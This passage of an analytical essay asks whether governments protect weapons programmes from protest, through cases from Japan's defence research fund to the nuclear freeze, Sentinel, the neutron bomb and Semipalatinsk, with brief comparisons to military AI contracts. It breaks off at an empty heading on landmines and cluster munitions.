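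Universities made 58 applications to the fund in 2015, 23 in 2016 and fewer than ten a year by the end of the decade. The steepest fall came before the Council's 2017 statement, while scientists were already debating the fund, so the statement cannot have been the only cause. But it did affect some projects. In 2018, Hokkaido University withdrew from fund-supported research on reducing drag on ships.

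Relations with the government became much worse in 2020, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars the Council had nominated as members. He never gave a specific reason. Several of the six had criticised government security legislation. Members of the ruling party also complained that the Council was obstructing defence research, and the government began to review how the Council worked.

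In June 2025, parliament passed a law turning the Council from a state body into a separate corporation, starting in October 2026. The government said the change would make the Council more independent and transparent. The new Council chooses its own members, so a prime minister can no longer block them as Suga did. But the prime minister appoints its auditors and the members of a committee that evaluates its work.

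Many scholars feared that the Council would lose more independence than it gained, and the Council asked parliament to amend the bill. Manabu Sakai, the minister responsible, added to these fears by telling legislators that members who kept making ideological or partisan claims could be dismissed. Opposition to military research could easily be treated as one of those claims. However, the law does not require the Council to approve of such research, and the new members could repeat the 2017 statement if they were willing to risk a dispute with the government.

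Universities had become more willing to take the money before the reorganisation took effect, making 44 applications in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The war in Ukraine and fear of China had probably changed some researchers' minds, and the basic grants that national universities depend on had been shrinking since 2004. The Council had also softened its position in 2022, when it told the government that researchers could no longer draw a simple line between civilian and military technology. Shrinking grants and changing opinion therefore explain the increase better than the 2025 law does.

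### What protection costs the state

Of these tools, criminal law has caused governments the most trouble. When the Court of Appeal ruled in June 2026, more than 700 cases involving Palestine Action were waiting in the criminal courts of England and Wales. Nobody had been convicted of supporting the group, according to the Associated Press. Mass arrests take up police time and lead to newspaper photographs of officers carrying away pensioners. A government would probably accept these problems to stop serious sabotage, but they are hard to justify for a student protest.

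Rules for universities are easy to pass and rarely produce such photographs. But a ministry cannot easily make reluctant researchers do good work, and universities are not always essential to defence research. During the Vietnam War, some American universities cut their ties with weapons laboratories, and the laboratories carried on without them. A law like Bavaria's is more useful for letting willing researchers do defence work than for recruiting unwilling ones.

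Grants cost more than a new rule, but they cause less resentment than arrests because researchers can turn them down. They also work slowly. Japan's fund took about ten years to attract more university applications than it had in its first year, and the government could not have known in 2019 that applications would recover. A ministry that needs an AI targeting system within two years would probably go to a company instead.

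None of these tools has much effect on opponents abroad. In 2018, foreign researchers threatened to boycott a South Korean university over its work with an arms company. They did not need Korean grants and were outside Korean jurisdiction.

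## Weapons programmes that continued despite mass opposition

American weapons programmes have continued despite protests much larger than those against Britain's ban on Palestine Action, in which a few thousand people accepted arrest. One protest brought close to a million people onto the streets of New York. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, Americans campaigned against nuclear tests, napalm, university weapons laboratories and the nuclear arms race itself, and in each case the weapons work went on for years. These cases show how governments kept the work going and what the protesters got instead of what they had asked for. They don't show how often governments win, because governments stopped or cut back some other programmes.

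### Nuclear testing

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The largest American test, in the Pacific in 1954, had about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, came down on a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. Scientists also found that strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, was getting into milk and other food.

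People could object to radioactive milk without understanding nuclear strategy. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests when he ran for president in 1956, though he lost badly. By 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling against nuclear testing. Organisers of a women's strike for peace in November 1961 claimed 50,000 participants in 60 American cities.

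The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, even though its own studies had raised doubts. Its chairman and senior Pentagon officials said the country had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower was more worried about opinion abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained to his advisers in 1954.

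The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 and tried to negotiate a permanent ban on all tests. They could not agree on inspections, which the United States wanted because an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

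The treaty banned the atmospheric tests that protesters opposed, but it would probably have failed in the Senate if the military chiefs had opposed it. President Kennedy won their support by accepting their conditions, which included a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, counted 1,051 American tests. Their figures imply 331 tests before the treaty, about 18 a year, and 720 after it, about 25 a year until testing stopped in 1992. Most of the tests in vertical shafts in Nevada helped develop new weapons, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), which now runs the old test site.

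The treaty may still have constrained weapons designers. Norris and Cochran estimate that the average underground explosion had about 7 per cent of the force of the average atmospheric one. But designers also wanted smaller warheads by then, so that several would fit on one missile, and a treaty signed in 1974 further limited the size of tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms, because it made underground testing routine.

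The treaty was also a great success for public health. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States. Ending the fallout removed the harm that had brought many people into the movement, and the movement shrank. The historian Paul Boyer reported in 1984 that the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. The treaty does not explain all of this fall, since the Cuban missile crisis had also passed. Boyer thought that the Vietnam War later drew activists away.

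Some underground tests still leaked radioactive gas that crossed borders. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that Washington and Moscow had a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise these leaks, in order to avoid public criticism of testing. Both governments evidently thought people would tolerate the tests as long as they did not hear about any fallout.

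A government could try something similar with military AI by requiring a person to approve every strike. This would ban killing without human intervention, the least popular use in the nine-country survey, but leave the targeting software, the drones and most of the laboratories' contracts in place. Like the end of atmospheric testing, the rule could be a real improvement and still make the remaining work easier to defend.

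### Napalm and Dow Chemical

Napalm is jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns, including skin. In 1965 the US government asked chemical companies for bids to make it for the Vietnam War, and Dow Chemical became the main supplier. Time's *Ire Against Fire* reports that a small Dow plant in Torrance, California, made virtually all the napalm that American forces used in Vietnam at the height of the protests. The military argued that napalm saved American lives because it could reach enemy soldiers in trenches and bunkers that ordinary bombs missed.

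One of the first protests against Dow took place in May 1966 at its New York offices, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website. The campaign then spread to universities across the country, where students tried to keep Dow's recruiters away. At Harvard, 250 students trapped the director of a Dow laboratory in a conference room for seven hours. Clergymen picketed its annual meetings, and activists organised a national boycott of its other products.

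Dow's president, H. D. Doan, replied publicly that the company made napalm under a government contract and had not invented it. He also called napalm a "grossly overexposed subject", which is understandable, because it hardly mattered to Dow's business. Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* put napalm at about 0.5 per cent of Dow's $1.6 billion annual sales, and The Pop History Dig cites an estimate that it never brought in more than $5 million in a year. Dow had very little to lose by giving up the contract, so it was about as vulnerable to such a campaign as any weapons supplier could be. Even so, it was hiring graduates at about the same pace as the year before.

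Dow's contract to make napalm ended in the spring of 1969, and the company stopped producing it. Dow kept so quiet about this that students at Notre Dame locked up one of its recruiters over napalm months later.

It is hard to say whether the protesters won. Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, an article in a local California newspaper, reports that Dow gave up the contract because of the bad publicity. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* concludes that the reason remains unclear. A company that no longer wants a contract can deliberately bid too high for the next one, which looks the same from outside as losing to a cheaper competitor.

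The difference mattered little to the military, which gave napalm production to a subsidiary of the American Electric Company. By December 1969, activists were planning a protest against the new supplier at Long Beach City Hall. Dow had needed only a small group of workers and three ingredients to make napalm, so the government could keep the programme going without protecting Dow.

The historian Robert Neer estimated in *Napalm* (2013) that the United States dropped about 388,000 tons of napalm on Indochina between 1963 and 1973. Because this total covers the whole war, it cannot show whether the change of supplier caused a shortage, and napalm use also depended on how much the United States was bombing. But supplies continued after Dow was replaced. In June 1972 a South Vietnamese aircraft dropped napalm on the village of Trang Bang, and a photograph of a nine-year-old girl, Phan Thi Kim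 Phuc, running from the attack became one of the best-known images of the war.

The campaign did damage Dow's reputation, and the company's name remained linked to napalm long after 1969. That might make another large company hesitate to take a similar contract. Such reluctance matters less if a small company with no consumer products is willing to take the contract instead, and AI suppliers may or may not be as easy to replace as Dow was.

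### University laboratories

Opponents of the Vietnam War also targeted the large laboratories that several universities ran for the military. The three best-known disputes were at MIT, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin. Protesters changed how two of these universities were connected with military research, but had much less effect on the research itself.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon landings and the Navy's nuclear missiles. It and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory accounted for almost 70 per cent of the university's $176 million research spending in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Protesters objected above all to the Instrumentation Laboratory's work on Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could send warheads to several targets at once. They thought the missile would accelerate the arms race.

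*Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own souvenir history, describes the dispute in detail. On 4 March 1969 students and professors stopped their research for a day. One morning that November, activists tried to block the laboratory's entrances, and the Cambridge police had cleared the streets by 9.45.

MIT put the laboratory on a one-year trial, during which it could work on technology with defence applications but could not take on new weapons systems intended for deployment. A faculty committee, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", checked its research proposals against this policy. For a few months, the committee had some real power over a nuclear weapons programme. Its doubts delayed a proposal to design the guidance for Trident, the Navy's next submarine missile. The laboratory considered this work essential to its future.

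In May 1970 MIT decided that the laboratory could not comply and would have to leave. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company, Draper Laboratory, in July 1973. Many of the student activists had hoped to keep it at MIT and turn it to peaceful research. Its departure removed it from the committee's control.

The Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, thought the laboratory important to defence and helped with the separation. The government transferred all of the laboratory's contracts to the new company. The Navy had already given the laboratory the Trident guidance system in 1971, and the missile entered service in 1979. Draper also designed the guidance for the Air Force's MX missile. In 1980 Draper's annual report still described strategic weapons guidance as its main work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, and a small group of residents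 was still protesting outside every Monday.

Draper also kept its supply of young engineers. Over the next 25 years, 725 MIT graduate students completed their degrees while working on the laboratory's projects as Draper Fellows.

Employment followed much the same pattern. The laboratory had more than 2,000 staff at the height of Apollo and slightly over 2,000 in 1988. About half of the earlier staff had worked on contracts for NASA, the space agency, so the share doing military work may well have risen. By 1995 the laboratory had 1,104 staff. Morgan and colleagues attribute the decline to three causes other than protest: the completion of the Trident II missile's development, the fall in defence spending as the Cold War ended, and a law that made it harder to award contracts without competition.

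**Stanford.** Stanford University owned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, compared with $16.4 million for the university itself. Some of SRI's work concerned chemical weapons and the suppression of guerrillas in Thailand.

That April, students occupied the university's Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days. They opened a child care centre in one room and used the laboratory's printing equipment to publish its secrets. About 8,000 people came to a rally on the day the occupation ended, and six days later the faculty senate effectively banned classified research from the campus.

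The trustees still had to decide what to do with SRI. Most members of a joint committee of students and faculty wanted to sell it on the condition that it avoid chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other work they found morally offensive. A more radical minority wanted Stanford to keep control and change the research, and warned that a sale on any terms would miss the main issue. In May the trustees chose to give up control of SRI without any restrictions. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI building, and police drove them back to campus with clubs and tear gas.

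When a second Stanford laboratory closed after the ban, 25 of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them. The protesters had therefore moved some of the university's military research to an organisation they could not influence. SRI continued to grow after the separation, according to *A History of Stanford Research Institute* by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, but this history does not report SRI's military work separately.

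The Army Mathematics Research Center in Wisconsin had only ten permanent academic staff, including its director, but it also brought in visiting researchers and advised Army bases. According to Science for the People's *Calculus for Conquest* (1973), the Army paid $1.3 million a year for the centre because it lacked enough mathematicians of its own. The magazine belonged to a movement of radical scientists who wanted to close the centre or give it civilian problems to solve, so its description of the centre's purpose is hostile.

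The centre tried to avoid attention. Its contract discouraged staff from mentioning possible military applications in public. When the director wrote a paper on whether an underground target would survive a heavy attack, his figures were too close to the real military problem, so he instead published new calculations about "ant hills at which rocks are being thrown".

In the early hours of 24 August 1970, four young men set off a bomb outside the building. According to On Wisconsin's *The Blast That Changed Everything*, the explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physics researcher and father of three young children, injured four other people and damaged 26 buildings.

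The bombing probably did more to protect the centre than anything the Army had done, because large protests in Madison mostly stopped afterwards. The university dropped "Army" from the centre's name, and that December it chose the centre as one of the first occupants of a new building on the edge of the campus (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2017). By January 1974 the centre was working under an Army contract again, while its opponents were still trying to rebuild their movement. Science for the People's *The Struggle Against Army Math* (1974) attributes the movement's collapse to shock at the death and to pressure from the FBI, grand juries and local police.

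The protesters never forced this centre to separate from its university. A history listed in INFORMS's *University of Wisconsin* dates the centre from 1956 to 1987, so it lasted longer after the bombing than before.

All three disputes made universities consider whether they should do secret military work, and Stanford's ban was a real change for its staff. But a university can end its own involvement by separating from a laboratory, which can then continue the work nearby. An AI company whose employees object to weapons work could do the same by transferring the contracts and the willing engineers to a separate firm.

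### The nuclear freeze

The freeze movement began with Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who thought existing peace groups were wrong to ask the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. In December 1979 she told them that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. She proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

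Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that support for a nuclear freeze averaged 72 per cent in five polls taken in 1983, with 20 per cent against. On 12 June 1982, protesters marched through New York to Central Park in the largest political demonstration the United States had seen. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, an extract from a later history, gives about three-quarters of a million.

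That autumn, freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. They passed in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. About 18 million people voted, 60 per cent of them in favour, according to *New York City, 1982*, an article by the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch.

The votes were not binding, and the Reagan administration tried to defeat the campaign. It argued that a freeze would benefit the Soviet Union, and Reagan said it would leave the United States "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that he had run a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies who travelled the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan also said "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union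 controlled it.

The government therefore protected these weapons programmes mostly through persuasion and votes in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican Senate rejected one. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states. Many people who told pollsters they supported a freeze must have voted for him.

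Spending on weapons rose throughout. The figures below come from the White House's historical budget tables. The right-hand column covers the Energy Department's defence work, mainly nuclear warheads and their materials, but also naval reactors and nuclear waste.

| Fiscal year | All national defence | Energy Department's defence work |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $134 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 1982 | $185 billion | $4.3 billion |
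| 1985 | $253 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 1989 | $304 billion | $8.1 billion |

Prices rose by about half between 1980 and 1989. After adjusting for inflation, defence spending rose by around 50 per cent, and the Energy Department's part of it by more than 80 per cent. The increases slowed after 1985, when Congress was also trying to reduce the budget deficit. The number of American warheads fell only slightly during the decade, from about 24,000 to 22,000, because most new weapons replaced old ones.

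Massachusetts approved the freeze in 1982. The next year, Cambridge voted on a proposal by activists to make the city a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened Draper's missile work there. People expected the measure to pass easily, but it lost by 60 per cent to 40. Draper's supporters had raised money from all over the country and presented the measure as a ban on research. Voters were apparently much more willing to ask two superpowers to freeze their arsenals than to put a local employer at risk. Forsberg's freeze proposal was popular partly because it did not require them to take that risk.

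The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes the New York march as the movement's high point, after which protest steadily declined. Arms control advanced after that decline. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in 1987 he and Reagan agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A 1991 treaty reduced long-range weapons, and the United States held its last nuclear test in 1992. By 1994 it had about 11,000 warheads, half as many as in 1989.

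### The dispute over what protest achieved

The nuclear weapons laboratories kept working through the whole period, and nobody in this dispute claims otherwise. The disagreement is about whether the protesters changed nuclear weapons policy.

The historian Lawrence Wittner thinks the movement against nuclear weapons changed US policy. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, admitted that the White House had feared for its weapons budget in Congress and for the 1984 election. On Wittner's account the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met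 its leaders and publicly credited anti-war groups with shaping his thinking. In Wittner's view, the movement and Gorbachev together left Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, little choice but to negotiate.

The remarks by Reagan's own officials are good evidence that the movement frightened the White House. But for several years the administration changed its speeches while leaving its weapons programmes alone. To prove his larger claim, Wittner would need to show that Reagan and Gorbachev made concessions they would not otherwise have made. Paul Lettow argued in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze movement. If so, Reagan's remark to Shultz may have reflected this old wish more than new pressure. Gorbachev's praise is also weaker evidence than it looks, since he was trying to win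 over Western audiences and had good reason to flatter them.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that citizens' movements have helped push American presidents into arms talks with Moscow. They could do this by threatening a president's popularity, giving members of Congress a reason to bargain over weapons money, or helping officials who already wanted to negotiate. In May 1982, two months after the freeze resolution, Reagan announced new talks on long-range missiles, which is consistent with Knopf's argument.

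Knopf's claim is easier to test than Wittner's because a president's decision to start talks has a date. Knopf would need to show that such decisions follow rises in protest more closely than they follow changes in Soviet behaviour, and that presidents were slower to negotiate in otherwise similar years with little protest. Even that would not show that protest slowed weapons building, because a president can negotiate for years, offer terms the other side is bound to refuse, and keep building weapons.

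In 1983 some moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, voted to fund the MX missile after Reagan promised to be more flexible in arms control talks. If the freeze movement increased the pressure for that promise, as Knopf's argument would suggest, it helped arms control but also contributed to a bargain that funded a new missile.

Reagan's admirers credit his strategy, arguing that the military build-up convinced Soviet leaders they could not win the arms race. Their best evidence is the 1987 treaty. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, the missiles began to arrive in 1983 despite enormous protests, and four years later Gorbachev accepted a similar bargain. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, Washington would have had no missiles to trade.

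That argument is serious, but the timing is also a problem for it. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, returned in 1985, and made its large concessions only under Gorbachev. The argument's proponents would need Soviet documents showing that the build-up changed minds in Moscow, and an explanation of why it had not changed the minds of Gorbachev's predecessors. The 1981 offer was partly an attempt to calm the European protesters, so the peace movement can also claim some credit for the treaty.

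Others think that Gorbachev was the main cause. In *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), Archie Brown emphasised Gorbachev's own ideas and his power as Soviet leader to act on them. The struggling Soviet economy also gave him a reason to spend less on weapons. This explanation fits the dates best, since the big agreements came after 1985 and the deepest cuts came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. But to rule out the movement as a cause, supporters of this explanation would have to show that Gorbachev would have reached the same ideas without his contacts with Western scientists and peace activists, and that an American president under no pressure at home would have responded to him.

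The evidence that protest mattered is stronger for the 1963 treaty, which stopped the fallout that the movement had complained about. But Kennedy also had other motives. Burr and Montford emphasise his fear that many more countries, above all China, would get the bomb. That fear would have justified a ban on all tests, which many campaigners also wanted. The treaty he got protected people from fallout but let the weapons laboratories continue testing for another 29 years.

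## Weapons programmes that governments stopped or cut back

In November 1969, President Nixon gave up all biological weapons, though the United States continued testing nuclear weapons underground in Nevada. Over the next four decades, governments moved a missile defence system away from cities, shelved a new nuclear warhead, closed a Soviet test site, and banned landmines and cluster munitions. These decisions count against the prediction that governments protect weapons work from the public, but only to the extent that public pressure caused them.

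### American biological weapons

From 1943, Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland worked on turning diseases such as anthrax into weapons. This work came to public attention through an incident involving a chemical weapon. In March 1968 an Army jet sprayed nerve agent over Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, and about 6,000 sheep on nearby ranches died or fell ill. The Army paid the ranchers but refused to accept blame. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw a television report about the sheep in February 1969 and began to demand information about chemical and biological weapons.

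Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review that spring. In November Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research. The State Department's Office of the Historian describes this as a unilateral decision that followed an internal debate. The administration hoped the decision would help persuade the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

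Officials did not think they were giving up much, for reasons Jonathan Tucker explained in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The military chiefs wanted to keep some biological weapons, but Laird did not. Secret trials over the Pacific had suggested that germs could kill people across a large area. This was another reason to stop, because the United States did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on that scale.

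The sheep deaths drew politicians' attention to these weapons, but Nixon kept the nerve agents that had caused them. The United States started making chemical weapons again in 1987 and did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023. If public anger had been the main reason Nixon gave up biological weapons, he would probably have given up chemical weapons first. Public opposition helped bring about the review, but Nixon chose which weapons to give up based on their military value.

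Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), an article for Nixon's own foundation, calls it the best in the nation. The Army kept another part of the base for research on defences against the diseases it had studied as weapons. In 2001, posted letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, which prompted the National Security Archive (2001) to publish documents on Nixon's decision. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory. Fort Detrick is the clearest example of a laboratory that lost its weapons work, yet it went on handling dangerous germs.

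The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Although the deaths were local, residents could not organise against the plant because they did not know what it did. The United States publicly questioned the official story in 1980 but did not resume making biological weapons. A government can apparently tolerate a rival having a weapon if it sees little use for that weapon itself.

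### The Sentinel missile defence system

Sentinel was a plan to shoot down Chinese nuclear missiles with nuclear-armed interceptors. The Johnson administration announced it in 1967, partly to stop Republicans from accusing it of neglecting defence before the 1968 election. The plan called for 480 long-range and 192 short-range interceptors (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*). Eight of the first ten areas the Army chose to survey were near major cities.

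The long-range interceptors could fly about 400 miles, so they did not need to be in the suburbs. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter from a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the only reason to put them there was so that the system could be expanded into a defence of cities against the Soviet Union. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had rejected such a defence as unworkable at any price, but other senior officials wanted to keep the option.

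In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, read in his local newspaper that the Army might put the missiles in Chicago's western suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the system for two weeks and then went to the press. One possible site was the town dump in Westchester, Illinois. A resident collecting signatures said, "We'd rather have the dump." At a village meeting, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people raised their hands against the missiles.

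The Army moved the Chicago site to another suburb and the Seattle site to a wealthy island nearby, and met new opposition in both places. More than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, to hear the Army defend a site where construction had already begun. A former Army official who attended warned the Pentagon the next morning that Congress might have to cancel the system if the rest of the country reacted the same way.

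The protests worked largely because they reached politicians who normally supported weapons programmes. Senator Henry Jackson, one of Sentinel's firmest supporters, helped persuade the Army to leave its first site in Seattle. Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, began to express doubts about the system while the Army was considering a site half a mile from his home.

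Defence Secretary Melvin Laird stopped work on the Sentinel missile defence system in February 1969. In March Nixon renamed it Safeguard, moved it away from the cities and changed its main purpose to protecting American missiles from a Soviet attack. Many of the scientists who had campaigned against Sentinel feared that they had only made missile defence easier to build. The 1963 test ban had similarly made it easier to continue nuclear testing.

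But Congress kept cutting the system after the suburbs were safe. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie, according to Brookings' *Missile Defense*, which puts the expected cost at $10.3 billion. The next year a Senate committee refused to approve four more sites. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited each country to two sites in 1972 and to one in 1974. The only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

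Homeowners' anger explains very well why the government moved the missile sites away from the cities. It explains the later cuts less directly, since few of the protesters still faced a site nearby. By then the debate was about whether the system would work, and many experts told Congress that an attacker could overwhelm it cheaply. Primack and von Hippel argue that the suburban protests turned missile defence into a national issue on which legislators felt entitled to make up their own minds. This is plausible, because Congress had supported Sentinel with votes from both parties before the protests. Laird also told Congress that he had accepted the 1972 treaty because he no longer expected legislators to fund the full system.

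Daniel Fink, one of the Pentagon officials who had put the Sentinel missile sites near cities, later said that he "just didn't foresee the outcry". An official who remembered Sentinel would choose remote sites from the start. The limits on missile defence lasted about 30 years, until the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It began placing new interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

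### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO wanted it for killing Soviet tank crews in West Germany, where the older nuclear shells would have destroyed many of the towns they were meant to defend. Congress had discussed the idea openly for years, attracting little notice, before Washington Post reporter Walter Pincus found money for it in the federal budget in June 1977. Critics soon described it as a weapon that killed people but spared property. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that without Pincus's articles the warheads "would have been deployed and nobody would have noticed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017).

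In August 1977 Americans favoured building the neutron bomb by 44 per cent to 37, and Congress approved the money that November with little debate. By 1978 polls found 47 per cent against it. The most important opposition was in Europe, where the warheads would have to be deployed. Van Dijk (2015), in *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, uses declassified Dutch, German and American documents to describe how the Dutch defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned over the bomb in March 1978. The Dutch parliament voted days later to oppose its production, and 50,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam.

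West Germany would accept the warheads only if another ally did too. Diplomats worked out a compromise in which the United States would make the warheads but offer not to deploy them if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missiles. The Dutch would be allowed to say nothing. Carter rejected the compromise because no ally had firmly promised to take the weapon and he did not want to bear the blame alone.

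On 7 April 1978, President Carter deferred production of neutron weapons. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) said the Pentagon would still go ahead with new warheads for the missile and gun that were to carry them, "leaving open the option" of adding the neutron components later.

Van Dijk found no evidence that Dutch resistance alone changed Carter's mind. He gives more weight to the public's general aversion to the weapon, which kept political support for deploying it from becoming strong enough. Brown's remark supports this, because the programme had no trouble until people heard about it. But Carter also disliked the weapon himself. His senior advisers wanted him to accept the compromise, and a president with fewer qualms might well have done so.

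In August 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered production without asking the Europeans for anything, since the warheads would stay in storage in the United States. Time's *Despite some European fears, the U.S. decides to build the neutron bomb* reported that he was unfazed by the outcry. The protesters had delayed production by only three years. But the warheads were meant to stop tanks in Germany, so they were of little use in the United States, and they never went to Europe. George H. W. Bush withdrew all such short-range weapons when the Cold War ended, and the United States destroyed its last neutron shell in 2003.

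The laboratories had plenty of work throughout. Under Carter they designed warheads that could be fitted with the neutron components later, and under Reagan the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California designed a third neutron weapon.

### The Semipalatinsk test site

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Togzhan Kassenova, who has written a history of the site, reports that the authorities did not allow local doctors to diagnose cancer. Public protest was dangerous. When people in Alma-Ata, the Kazakh capital, demonstrated in 1986 against Moscow's choice of a new party leader, the police and army arrested thousands and beat hundreds, according to Rozsa's *The Nevada Movement*.

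By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made public criticism much safer. That February, two underground tests released radioactive gas, and Geiger counters in a nearby military settlement detected it. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, abandoned his script during a television broadcast to talk about the leaks and called a public meeting. Two days later, according to Qalam's *Kazakhstan Is Still Paying the Price for Nuclear Tests*, about 5,000 people came to a hall that held about 400. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with protesters at the American test site.

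The movement collected more than a million signatures in March alone, according to its own timeline, *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990). That summer, 50,000 people demonstrated on the steppe, according to Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024).

Kazakhstan's coal miners also gave the movement economic power by threatening to strike over the tests. After an explosion on 19 October 1989, the miners and activists warned that another would lead to strikes at all the republic's major enterprises. There were no more tests at Semipalatinsk. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) quotes Igor Krupko, an official at a UNESCO centre in Almaty, as saying that the movement stopped 11 of the 18 explosions planned for 1989.

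Sorbello and Fisk add that Kazakhstan's new leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, made the final decision and could win easy popularity by closing the site. He closed it on 29 August 1991, just after a failed coup in Moscow, with a decree that cited the demands of the Kazakh public. By then the Soviet government had made Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, its main test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kazakhstan Closes Nuclear Testing Range*.

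Public pressure probably achieved more here than in any of the American cases, since Rozsa notes that Soviet officials repeatedly credited the movement with the decision to stop testing. But Gorbachev was not strongly attached to testing. He had suspended all Soviet tests for 18 months from August 1985, well before the movement existed. A different government from the one that wanted the weapons finally closed the site. The Soviet Union held one more test in the Arctic in 1990, and Russia later inherited the Soviet warheads and design laboratories.

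Semipalatinsk was under one-party rule when the protests began, so authoritarian governments cannot always ignore such movements. But the protests succeeded only after the party had relaxed its control. Ten years earlier, nobody had been free to ask why people had died in Sverdlovsk.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

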